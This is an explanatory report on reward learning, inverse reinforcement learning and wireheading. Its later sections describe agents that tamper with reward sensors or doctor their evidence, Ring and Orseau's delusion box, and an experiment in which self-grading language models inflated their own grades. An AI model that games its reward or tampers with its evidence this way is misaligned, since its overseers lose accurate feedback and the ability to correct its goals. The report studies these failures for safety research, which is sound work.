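# Reward learning and inverse reinforcement learning: what each assumes the reward says about human utility

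## Rewards, utilities and the agents that learn them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program or a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number. In a video game it is the score, and the whole task is to get a high one. Most tasks people want done have no score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) mention ordering food, answering emails and running a business, where the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the job done.

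Researchers can write a reward function by hand, fit one to people's judgements, or infer one from people's behaviour. Some design machines that treat a person's preferences as unknown and learn about them while helping. The word "reward" has a different meaning in each of these designs. Economists and philosophers use an older word, "utility", for numbers that represent a person's preferences, and treating the two words as synonyms causes much confusion.

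### A walk to the café

The usual model of a series of decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, a person starts at home and wants a coffee from the café at the end of the street.

A state is a situation the person can be in: home, street or café. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as a minimal set of variables that, together with later inputs, determines the system's future regardless of its past. An action is something the person can do in a state. At home they can go on or stay, and in the street they can go on or turn back. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, and for now every action succeeds. A policy is a rule for picking actions, such as "always go on".

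The reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state, action or transition. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists all three versions. For example, a reward function might assign −1 to leaving home, −1 to turning back, 0 to staying in, and 10 to reaching the café, which ends the walk. The reward signal is the sequence of numbers an agent receives while it acts. It should match the reward function, but a faulty sensor or a careless supervisor can make it differ.

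A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward two steps away for 81%. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a sequence of events. Walking straight to the café has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Waiting at home for one step first has a return of 0 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 7.2.

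The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Under "always go on", the street has a value of 10 and home has a value of 8. The action value, written Q, is the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, so it measures how much better or worse the action is than following the policy.

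| State and action | Reward | Next state | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, go on | −1 | Street | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 0 |
| Home, stay | 0 | Home | 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | −0.8 |
| Street, go on | +10 | Café | 10 | 0 |
| Street, turn back | −1 | Home | −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 | −3.8 |

No action has a positive advantage, so "always go on" is an optimal policy. In the first two rows, staying in has the higher reward but going out has the higher action value, so a person who looks only one step ahead stays in and never gets any coffee.

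The word "expected" matters when transitions are uncertain. Suppose roadworks stop the walker one time in five, giving a reward of −1 and leaving them in the street to try again. The value of the street, V, then satisfies V = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.9V), which gives about 9.5, and the value of home falls to about 7.6. This is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that reinforcement learning essentially solves such equations from samples of experience, whereas the older method of dynamic programming requires knowing the transitions and rewards beforehand.

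The same vocabulary applies to language models as well as walks. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a language model's writing as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. All of these are known exactly, but the reward function is missing, and someone has to build it from data.

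### Utility and reward

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, or to whole histories, to represent someone's preferences. If the person prefers getting coffee to staying in, getting coffee gets the higher number. If the numbers only have to reproduce a ranking, any numbers in the right order will do.

Choices between gambles give more information about a person's utilities. If a soaking in the rain has a utility of 0 and a coffee has a utility of 1, then someone who is indifferent between staying at home and a gamble with a 60% chance of coffee and a 40% chance of a soaking gives home a utility of 0.6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s when this procedure works. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, must have no outcome so good or bad that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else, and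 must not change their preference between two gambles when the same third gamble is mixed into both. Preferences meet these four axioms if and only if they follow the expected value of some utility function. The function's zero and unit remain arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) applies the theorem to entire histories of an agent's experience, which makes the comparison with reward fairly direct.

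A utility function can assign a number to a day as a whole. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers. The difference matters when the value of one part of a day depends on another part. Suppose the café no longer ends the walk, and the person prefers one round trip for coffee to none, but thinks two are worse than one. That preference is sensible, but if the only states are home, street and café, every identical round trip adds the same amount to the return, apart from a slight reduction for later trips due to discounting. To match the preference, the amount would have to be positive for the first trip and negative for the second. One fix is to include the number of coffees drunk in the state.

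A utility function over histories does not guarantee a reward function over the steps as one has chosen to describe them. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives stronger axioms under which the utility of a finite history is the sum of rewards for its individual transitions. Whether human preferences come close to satisfying such axioms is contentious.

Authors do not use "reward" and "utility" consistently, which can confuse anyone who reads across fields. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat "the reward or utility function" as a single object, as economists commonly do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses "true reward function" for a designer's preferences over outcomes and "proxy reward function" for what the agent optimises instead. In this report's terms, the designer's preferences are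 a utility function and the proxy is a reward function. The designer is then also the principal, the person or group whose utility the agent ought to serve.

Some of this is professional habit. Rawat contrasts a "control culture", in which engineers take the objective as given and look for a good policy, with an "inference culture", in which economists put most of their effort into estimating the objective from data. An economist who estimates the objective from people's choices is making a claim about those people, whereas an engineer can call the objective a reward without making one.

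### Three learning problems

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the states it visited, the actions it took and the rewards it received. It seeks a policy with a high expected return.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner has a record of someone else's behaviour and usually a model of the environment, but no rewards. It looks for the reward function that best explains the behaviour.

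In reward learning, people give feedback, for instance by comparing two pieces of behaviour, rating behaviour or demonstrating a task. The learner fits a reward function, called a reward model, to this feedback, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an agent to maximise it.

In the coffee drinker example, a reinforcement learning agent is given the rewards, −1 and +10, and learns which walk to take. An IRL researcher with a street map watches the person set out each morning and infers the rewards from the walk they take. In reward learning, someone shows the person two possible mornings and asks which is better.

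IRL dates from 1998, when Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* posed the problem of determining an agent's reward function from its behaviour. According to Arora and Doshi, one intended use was to model humans and animals, whose rewards are hard to specify directly. Another attraction was that a reward function carries over to a changed environment better than a policy does. If the street to a café closes, a policy of walking down it no longer works, but the desire for coffee can still guide the choice of another route. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, found that there are many, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Economists had been working on much the same problem for longer. Rawat and Rust trace the economic work to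 1987, when Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of single choices to sequences of choices.

"Reward learning" can mean learning from a reward signal, as a rat in a maze or a reinforcement learning agent does. It can also mean learning a reward function. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), for example, the robot's task is to learn from human behaviour a function that assigns a reward to each trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions. From here on, the phrase has only this second meaning.

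Authors also disagree about where IRL belongs. Leike and colleagues use "reward modelling" to mean learning a reward function from a user and then optimising it, and they count IRL as the version in which the feedback consists of trajectories of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues likewise treat IRL as reward learning from demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar list IRL and preference-based reinforcement learning as separate problem settings, because the first starts from a dataset of behaviour and the second from stated preferences. They also review all of language-model alignment "through the lens of" IRL, though. Gammelli and colleagues classify IRL as a form of imitation learning.

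The broader grouping is convenient because all these methods produce a reward function and many share their mathematics. The narrower one preserves an important difference in what people are trying to do. A person walking to a café is trying to get coffee, while a person comparing two mornings on a screen is trying to answer a question, and people can make different kinds of mistakes in each case.

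### From utility to choices

Nobody chooses the best option every time. Anyone who infers rewards from choices therefore needs a choice model, an assumed rule by which a person's utility produces the choices or judgements that others observe. The standard rule makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of β times its score:

P(option) = exp(β × score of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × score) over all the options

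Machine learning researchers call this Boltzmann rationality or softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. For a choice between two options, it is the Bradley–Terry model. The options need not be listed explicitly. Jeon and colleagues apply the rule to a person who picks one of two trajectories, a person who demonstrates one trajectory out of all the possible ones, and a person who hits a robot's off switch instead of letting it continue.

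The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably a person chooses the option with the higher action value. At home, the coffee drinker has action values of 8 for going out and 7.2 for staying in. With β at 0, the values have no effect and the person goes out half the time. With β at 1 they go out 69% of the time, and with β at 5, 98%. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. In the street, where turning back would lose 3.8 rather than 0.8, a β of 1 is enough for the person to make the better choice 98% of the time. The rule makes mistakes rarer the more value they lose, which is a large part of its appeal.

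Only the product of β and the score enters the formula, so a person with scores of 16 and 14.4 and a β of 0.5 behaves exactly like one with scores of 8 and 7.2 and a β of 1. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether someone has strong preferences or chooses carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is not identifiable without a separate reward function to calibrate it, and that common practice in effect sets it to 1.

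The randomness in a person's choices has more than one explanation. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule for a satisficer, someone content to come within a certain distance of the best reward on average; the more slack the person allows, the lower the β. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust set out, the person makes no mistakes. Each option carries extra utility that the person can see and the observer cannot, and if these extras follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the observer ends up with the same formula. (Rawat and Rust use β for the discount factor and write 1/σ for the β used here.) The 31% of mornings on which the coffee drinker stays in are lapses if the person is satisficing, but in the economists' version staying in really was better on those mornings, perhaps because of a good book. The data are identical, but a machine meant to help should presumably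 nudge the person out of the door in the first case and leave them alone in the second.

Neither explanation covers consistent bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that a fixed β treats every departure from the best choice as uniform noise. A person who always overestimates the length of the walk errs in the same direction each time, and no single value of β describes them well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the rule is useful but argues for richer models of limited rationality. The rule is still the default, and most formulations of reward learning and IRL contain some version of it.

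They differ in the score they use, which may be the reward of a whole trajectory or, in a variant Jeon and colleagues mention, the action value of a single action. When people compare short clips of behaviour, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) identifies two candidates for the score. The dominant one is partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. The other is regret, which measures how far the clip falls short of optimal behaviour, so a clip with less regret scores higher.

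Mistaking regret for partial return can reverse the inferred order of two rewards. Suppose the coffee drinker compares two one-step clips, one of leaving home and one of staying in, with β = 1. Scored by partial return, the clips get −1 and 0, and the formula gives a 27% chance that the person prefers leaving. Scored by regret, they get 0 and −0.8, and the chance is 69%. If the person judges by regret but the researcher assumes partial return, the researcher sees 69% and concludes that the reward for leaving home is 0.8 higher than for staying in, when it is actually 1 lower. The fitted reward function implies that the person enjoys walking out of the door, when they only enjoy what comes afterwards.

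*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds a third candidate, the change in expected return over the clip, and cites evidence that both this score and regret fit a set of human preferences better than partial return does. Partial return remains popular partly because it makes the reward function simpler to learn.

A formula with "reward" in it therefore settles very little until one knows the answers to some further questions:

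- Whose reward is it? The numbers may belong to the agent, to the person who demonstrates a task, to a paid rater, or to a principal who is none of these.
- What does the learner observe? It may receive the rewards themselves, or only actions, comparisons or ratings that depend on them.
- What does the method assume about the person? This covers the choice model, the score inside it and the value of β, along with what the person knows about the situation.
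- Is the reward the goal, or is it evidence about the goal? An agent whose goal is the reward signal does just as well by tampering with the source of the signal, which researchers call wireheading. For an agent whose goal is someone else's utility, a tampered signal is merely bad evidence.

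## Reward as the goal and reward as evidence about a principal's goal

An agent that treats reward as its goal and one that treats reward as evidence about someone else's goal behave in much the same way until they can tamper with the reward signal. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) objected that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, a goal people do not share, and proposed an alternative called a value learner.

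### Reinforcement learners and value learners

Dewey compares agents that plan over histories. A history is the full record of an agent's actions and observations up to some final moment. The agent works out how probable each history would be if it took a given action, gives each history a score, and picks the action with the highest expected score.

A reinforcement learner's score is the sum of the rewards in the history. An agent with a fixed utility function uses U(h) instead, the number that its designers' rule assigns to the history h. A value learner has a whole set of candidate utility functions and averages over them:

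value of action a = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

Here P(h | past, a) is the predicted probability of h, given what has happened so far and the action under consideration. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function if h happens. The designers have to supply P(U | h), which amounts to a rule about what counts as evidence of what people want.

The formula weights the candidates by what the agent will know at the end of the history, not by what it knows now. *Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's proposal, explains why with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can check which. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking subtracts 0.1. If the drone weights the candidates by its present beliefs, flying to either place is worth 0.5 and checking first is worth only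 0.4, because both destinations still look equally good after the check. The drone therefore has no reason to check. If it weights them by the beliefs it will have after checking, checking first is worth 0.9, so it has a reason to learn where the customer is.

The essay also argues that the formula is less novel than it seems. The inner sum depends only on h, so it is itself a utility function over histories, and every value learner behaves exactly like some agent with a fixed utility function. How well the design works then depends on P(U | h). If people supply the evidence and the agent can influence them, some histories will score well because the agent changed the evidence. As a test, the essay suggests imagining that the agent has a button that rewrites human brains and asking whether pressing it has positive expected utility by the agent's own formula. If it does, the design has a problem,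 even if the agent's only task is to sort pictures of digits.

### Wireheading

In 1954 Olds and Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. The rats pressed it compulsively and neglected to eat. Wireheading is named after such experiments, and in AI the term covers interfering with how reward is measured as well as how it is delivered.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which covers any exploitation of a flawed reward. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward when its camera sees no dirt. If it sweeps the dirt under a rug, the camera is working as intended, but the designers have chosen a poor measure of cleanliness. If it puts a cloth over the camera, it is wireheading. A better reward function might stop the robot from hiding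 dirt, but preventing it from covering the camera requires a design in which it cannot control the measurement or has no reason to.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an agent with access to a "delusion box", a program of the agent's choosing that rewrites its observations before they reach it. A reinforcement learner can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth more than p. Leaving it alone is worth less than p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent always receives the maximum reward in worlds without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, this threshold is two-thirds.

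Replacing the reward with a goal does not help if the goal is about observations. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent built to bring about a certain sequence of observations will use the box to produce that sequence, and that an agent built to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Of the four types they consider, only the agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has a reason to leave the box alone, since the box would cut it off from that environment.

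In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed agents that first infer a model of their environment and then compute utility from that model's state. In one example, utility is 1 when a particular man, John Smith, is healthy and 0 otherwise. Altering its own observations would make such an agent worse at estimating John Smith's health and therefore worse at improving it, and in Hibbard's examples the agent does not use the delusion box.

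Africa and Ting tested the incentive on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one condition, a model answered a question, graded its own answer, and received the grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an external score. After 500 rounds of training on summarising news articles, the self-rewarding Llama received a reward of about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. A version that did not grade itself and was trained on the external score reached about 0.20 on both reward and accuracy.

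Some of the inflated grading had nothing to do with reward. On summarisation, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward, but also by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. Inflated grading also did not always ruin task performance, since the self-rewarding Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right. The experiment gave the models almost direct control over their reward, so it is not surprising that high grades raised it. It does show how quickly ordinary training can produce this strategy, and that task performance can suffer badly as a result. It does not establish what goal, if any, the models had by the end.

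### Inner reward and observed reward

Hibbard's agents need someone to write their utility function. This is hard for a vague aim such as making people happy, and harder still if the function must refer to states inside a neural network that nobody can read. Reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty because a supervisor who is pleased with the agent can give it a high reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep that convenience while treating the reward as evidence about the supervisor's goal instead of as the agent's goal.

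In their model the agent takes one action, a, which leads to a state of the world, s. A principal with the true utility function u* looks at the state and assigns it an inner reward, u*(s). Before this number reaches the agent it passes through a function d_s, which is part of the state and describes what the sensors do to the number. The agent sees only the observed reward:

r = d_s(u*(s))

If the principal is a chess judge, the inner reward might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. When the agent's sensors work properly, d_s leaves the inner reward unchanged, so the agent observes the reward the judge gave. If the agent has reprogrammed its sensors to always report 1, d_s maps every inner reward to 1, so a lost game has an inner reward of −1 and an observed reward of 1. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) later built the same distinction between inner and observed reward into the Markov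 decision process in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*.

The agent has two sets of beliefs, B about what will happen and C about what the principal might want. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in s. C(u) is the prior probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the total prior probability of all the utility functions that assign the number r to s. When the agent observes r in s, it discards every utility function that assigns s a different number and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1, which gives the posterior C(u | s, r).

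Everitt and Hutter can then write down what each kind of agent maximises.

- RL agent: V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) Σᵣ B(r | s) × r
- Utility agent: V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) × u(s)
- Value reinforcement learner: V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) Σᵣ B(r | s) Σᵤ C(u | s, r) × u(s)

The utility agent's formula does not include the reward, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with the reward. In the RL agent's formula, the reward is the whole payoff. The value reinforcement learner uses the reward only to infer which utility function is correct and then values the state by that function, so one would expect it to behave much more like the utility agent than the RL agent.

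### A robot with a feedback button

Suppose the coffee drinker buys a household robot that does not know what its owner likes to drink. The owner has a feedback button that outputs 1 for satisfaction and 0 otherwise. The robot can serve tea, serve coffee, or tape the button down so that it always outputs 1. It considers three hypotheses about the owner's utility function, each assigning 1 to one of these outcomes and 0 to the other two. It gives the tea and coffee hypotheses a probability of 0.49 each, and gives 0.02 to the hypothesis that the owner wants the button taped down.

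The button works properly when the robot serves a drink, so the robot should forecast a 49% chance of a 1 after serving either tea or coffee. After taping the button, it should forecast a 1 with certainty.

| Outcome | Forecast chance of observing 1 (B) | Prior chance that the outcome is worth 1 (C) | Value to the RL agent | Value to the value reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
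| Coffee | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Taped button | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

The RL agent tapes the button, as expected, and so does the value reinforcement learner. The owner gets no coffee in either case. When the taped button reports 1, only the odd candidate is consistent with that reward, so its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.02/0.02 = 1. The learner therefore concludes that the owner wanted the button taped and that the outcome is worth 1.

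The agreement in the last two columns is no accident of the numbers. After observing r in state s, every candidate still in play assigns s exactly the number r. An average of numbers that all equal r is r:

Σᵤ C(u | s, r) × u(s) = r

Replacing that sum with r turns the value reinforcement learner's formula into the RL agent's formula. Each action then has the same value for both agents, so an agent that tries to serve someone else's utility, and uses rewards only as evidence about it, can be just as prone to wireheading as one that seeks only reward.

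The trouble arises because the learner updates on the observed reward as though it were the inner reward. A taped button produces an observed reward of 1 whoever the owner is and whatever they want, so that reward carries no information. A better-informed robot would leave its probabilities at 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and would therefore value taping the button at 0.02. Everitt and Hutter accept that an agent with an accurate account of how its sensors turn inner rewards into observed ones would probably not wirehead. They doubt that designers could supply one, because it would have to describe, for every state, what has happened to the sensors.

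### The consistency condition

Their solution uses a mismatch that the agent can detect without knowing anything about its sensors. In the table, the two columns of probabilities agree for the drinks and disagree for the taped button. Everitt and Hutter assume that they agree wherever the sensors are honest, and call an action consistency preserving if, in every state it might lead to and for every reward r,

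B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The agent's forecast of the reward it will see must match its prior estimate of the state's worth to the principal. The constrained agent picks the best action among those that meet this condition. For taping the button, the forecast reward is 1 and the prior estimate is 0.02, so the condition rules that action out and the robot serves a drink.

A few lines of algebra show why this removes the incentive in general. Write [u(s) = r] for a quantity that equals 1 if u assigns r to s and 0 if it does not. Bayes' rule gives C(u | s, r) = C(u) × [u(s) = r] / C(r | s). If the condition holds, the posterior that the agent expects to have, averaged over the rewards it might see, is

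Σᵣ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r)
= Σᵣ C(r | s) × C(u) × [u(s) = r] / C(r | s)
= C(u) × Σᵣ [u(s) = r]
= C(u)

The last step works because u assigns exactly one number to s. Substituting C(u) into the value function leaves

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) Σᵤ C(u) × u(s)

When choosing among the permitted actions, the agent ranks states by what it already believes about the principal's goal. The observed reward doesn't affect this ranking, so the agent gains nothing by producing evidence that makes a state look better than it is.

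Everitt and Hutter call this equality between the expected posterior and the prior expected-ethics preservation, after a principle that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. The agent can still learn. They compare it to looking in a fridge, where deciding to look should not change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. If the robot serves tea and sees a 1, it becomes certain that its owner likes tea. If it sees a 0, the probability of coffee rises to 0.49/0.51, or about 96%. The robot expects a 0 with probability 0.51, so the expected probability of coffee is 0.51 × 0.96, or about 0.49, the same as the prior. Taping the button would violate the principle because it would be certain to reduce the probability of coffee to zero, before the owner had expressed any opinion.

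Maximising the last formula directly, without the condition, may seem simpler, and it would work for a one-off decision. Over a series of decisions, an agent built this way would either never update its beliefs about the principal or have a slightly different goal after each update. An agent that judges the future by its current beliefs has a reason to prevent its goals from changing, so it might avoid learning, much as the drone with fixed beliefs had no reason to find out where its customer was. Everitt and Hutter's agent still values outcomes by its future beliefs, and the condition only limits how it may arrive at them.

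They also tried the idea in a toy simulation with five underlying situations and four kinds of sensor: an accurate one, one that reversed the sign of the reward, one that always reported −3 and one that always reported 3. The RL agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent was permitted only actions that led to accurate sensors. The simulation had only twenty states, one for each pairing of situation and sensor, and the agent could go directly to any of them, so the simulation checks the algebra more than it tests the method.

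### How much the condition assumes

The proof requires B and C to agree in honest states, which can be hard to guarantee. Everitt and Hutter suggest, among other options, starting with a few states that the designers know to be honest and using the agent's reward forecasts there to solve for the prior. This is easy for the robot. Its forecasts for tea and coffee give those two hypotheses 0.49 each, which leaves 0.02 for the rest. In Everitt and Hutter's simulation, which had ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. Nobody has a list of candidates for an agent in the real world, and they leave open how to choose one and what happens if no prior over it fits the forecasts exactly.

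The condition is also very strict. It must hold in every state an action could lead to, so the robot may not make tea if there is a one-in-a-million chance that the button will jam while the kettle boils. Everitt and Hutter ask whether it would be enough for the condition to hold on average or approximately, but a little slack could be dangerous. Suppose the robot can serve tea and reverse the wiring, so that satisfaction produces a reward of 0 and dissatisfaction a reward of 1. It would then forecast a reward of 1 with probability 0.51, against a prior of 0.49. The strict condition rules this out because the two probabilities differ by 0.02, but a tolerance of 0.03 would allow it. If the robot dropped the odd hypothesis and gave tea and coffee 0.5 each, even the strict condition would allow the reversed button, and the robot would learn the opposite of what its owner wants. Everitt and Hutter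 acknowledge that some tampering can satisfy the condition, and they rely on the further assumption that an agent with no incentive to tamper will not do so.

That assumption is most plausible for an agent that acts only once. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that keep acting while they learn, and require that no policy change the reward function the agent expects to end up with. This condition is closely related to expected-ethics preservation, and they show that it is not enough. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets the reward function for its side. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions. Swapping still leaves an even chance of each, so the expected reward function stays the same. But after a swap the agent earns its reward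 by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An agent that can move again after the toss therefore has a good reason to swap. In Everitt and Hutter's model the agent has no later move, so it never gets this opportunity.

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Everitt and Hutter moved on to sequences of actions and defined misalignment as the expected absolute difference between the agent's utility and the designer's, after rescaling both to have the same mean and spread. This definition still emphasizes whose utility the agent pursues, and it applies to agents that can alter their goals as well as their sensors.

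Finally, the condition cannot correct a bad prior. If the robot were certain from the start that its owner wanted the button taped, its forecast and its prior would both be 1, and it would tape the button. Everitt and Hutter note that some utility functions favor tampering, such as one that values whatever the sensors report. No observed reward can count as evidence against such a function, because the function is consistent with all of them. They suggest restricting the candidates to functions that ignore the state of the sensors, but this requires some of the specification work that learning from rewards was meant to avoid.

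### Behaviour as evidence

Everitt and Hutter argue that inverse reinforcement learning faces the same problem, even though the agent learns from what the principal does and there is no reward signal to seize. In their example, a chess-playing agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that its principal wants it to win and 1/3 to the hypothesis that the principal wants it to lose, perhaps because the opponent is a child. It can steer towards a neutral position, worth 0 on both hypotheses, or lose, which is worth −1 on the first and 1 on the second. By its prior, losing is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so it should prefer the neutral position.

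Suppose the agent can also set its reward sensor to report 1. If it loses and sets the sensor to 1, the only hypothesis that fits the evidence is that the principal wanted a loss, so losing is now worth 1. The agent has made itself believe the less likely hypothesis because that hypothesis is easier to satisfy.

To turn the value reinforcement learner into an IRL agent, Everitt and Hutter let r stand for an action of the principal, and let C(r | s, u) be the probability that a principal with utility u would take that action. Their principal does not adapt to the agent, whereas the human in an assistance game can. Suppose the chess agent watches the principal play, and the principal plays for the result they prefer 90% of the time. If the agent doctors its video feed to show the principal playing to lose, the probability that the principal prefers losing rises from 33% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.067),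 or about 82%. Losing is then worth 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 to the agent, more than the 0 it can get honestly. A longer doctored video would bring this value closer to 1.

An agent can tamper with its evidence only if it can act while still collecting it. Armstrong and colleagues point out that learning a reward function and optimising it usually happen at different stages. An agent that learns from a fixed archive of recorded games and stops learning before it makes a move cannot tamper with that evidence. It also cannot correct its mistakes later, and the ability to do so is a large part of the reason for having an agent learn while it acts. Everitt and Hutter expect a version of the consistency condition to work for IRL but leave it to future work.

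### The experience machine

Philosophers have been discussing a similar choice since 1974, when Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked. *The Experience Machine*, from God and the Good Life, describes the person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, believing that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. In a later version, the person enters for life and forgets having done so. Nozick thought that most people would refuse because they want to actually do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of it.

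Everitt and Hutter observe that an RL agent would enter the experience machine and a utility agent would not. The RL agent's formula contains only observed reward, and the machine delivers the highest possible amount of it. The utility agent values the state of the world, and no novel is written there while the agent is in the machine. The unconstrained value reinforcement learner has the same value function as the RL agent, so it would also enter, and it would conclude that its principal wanted it to float in a tank.

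A person who refuses to enter the machine judges the life inside it by what they care about now, even though they would be perfectly content once inside. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the same kind of reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now.

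According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in a 2014 study by Weijers were averse to plugging into the machine, as were 71% of those who read a shorter version of the scenario in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven. Philosophers long took this aversion as strong evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. That evidence has since weakened, because about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study rejected part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down, and other refusals may reflect a preference for whatever life one already has.

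These doubts affect what we can learn from the machine about human well-being, and whether people treat their own pleasure as a goal or as evidence is also disputed. The comparison between agents is unaffected, because designers can build an agent with either formula whatever people value. But the doubts do matter for what the agent should believe about its principal. Some people would choose the machine, and an agent that serves one of them may have good reason to help that person into it, though it would still have no reason to enter the machine itself.

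## The reward inside an agent and the aim it is meant to serve

Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that would pursue its principal's goal rather than its rewards. A designer can instead build an agent that pursues reward, and choose a reward function that leads it to do what the designer wants. A reward function that differs from the designer's goal often works better than one that matches it exactly.

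Suppose the coffee drinker sends a robot to the café. With the rewards from the earlier example, −1 for leaving home and 0 for staying in, a robot that looks only one step ahead never leaves. If its designer raises the reward for leaving to 1, the robot goes out, and once in the street it prefers the café to turning back. Nobody values leaving home for its own sake, so the new reward doesn't match the designer's objective, but the robot gets the coffee. A robot that looks two steps ahead would reach the café with the original rewards.

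### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of reward into a search problem. They take a learning agent A, a set of reward functions it could have, a range of environments and a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history h. The agent learns from the reward and never sees its fitness. The optimal reward function is

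r* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(h), where h is the history of A learning from r in an environment drawn from the range

This definition does not require r* to resemble F. In one experiment, the agent lived in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry, and drinking added nothing. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

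The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being neither and 1 for being only thirsty. A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 per step if it was also thirsty, although thirst does not appear in the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty also mattered, as some functions made quenching thirst so rewarding that the agent was rarely thirsty but did not eat much.

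With unlimited time, the agent's learning algorithm would have learned the value of water itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that, in general, a separate internal reward helps because it compensates for an agent's limits. They tested this on several kinds of limit, including poor perception.

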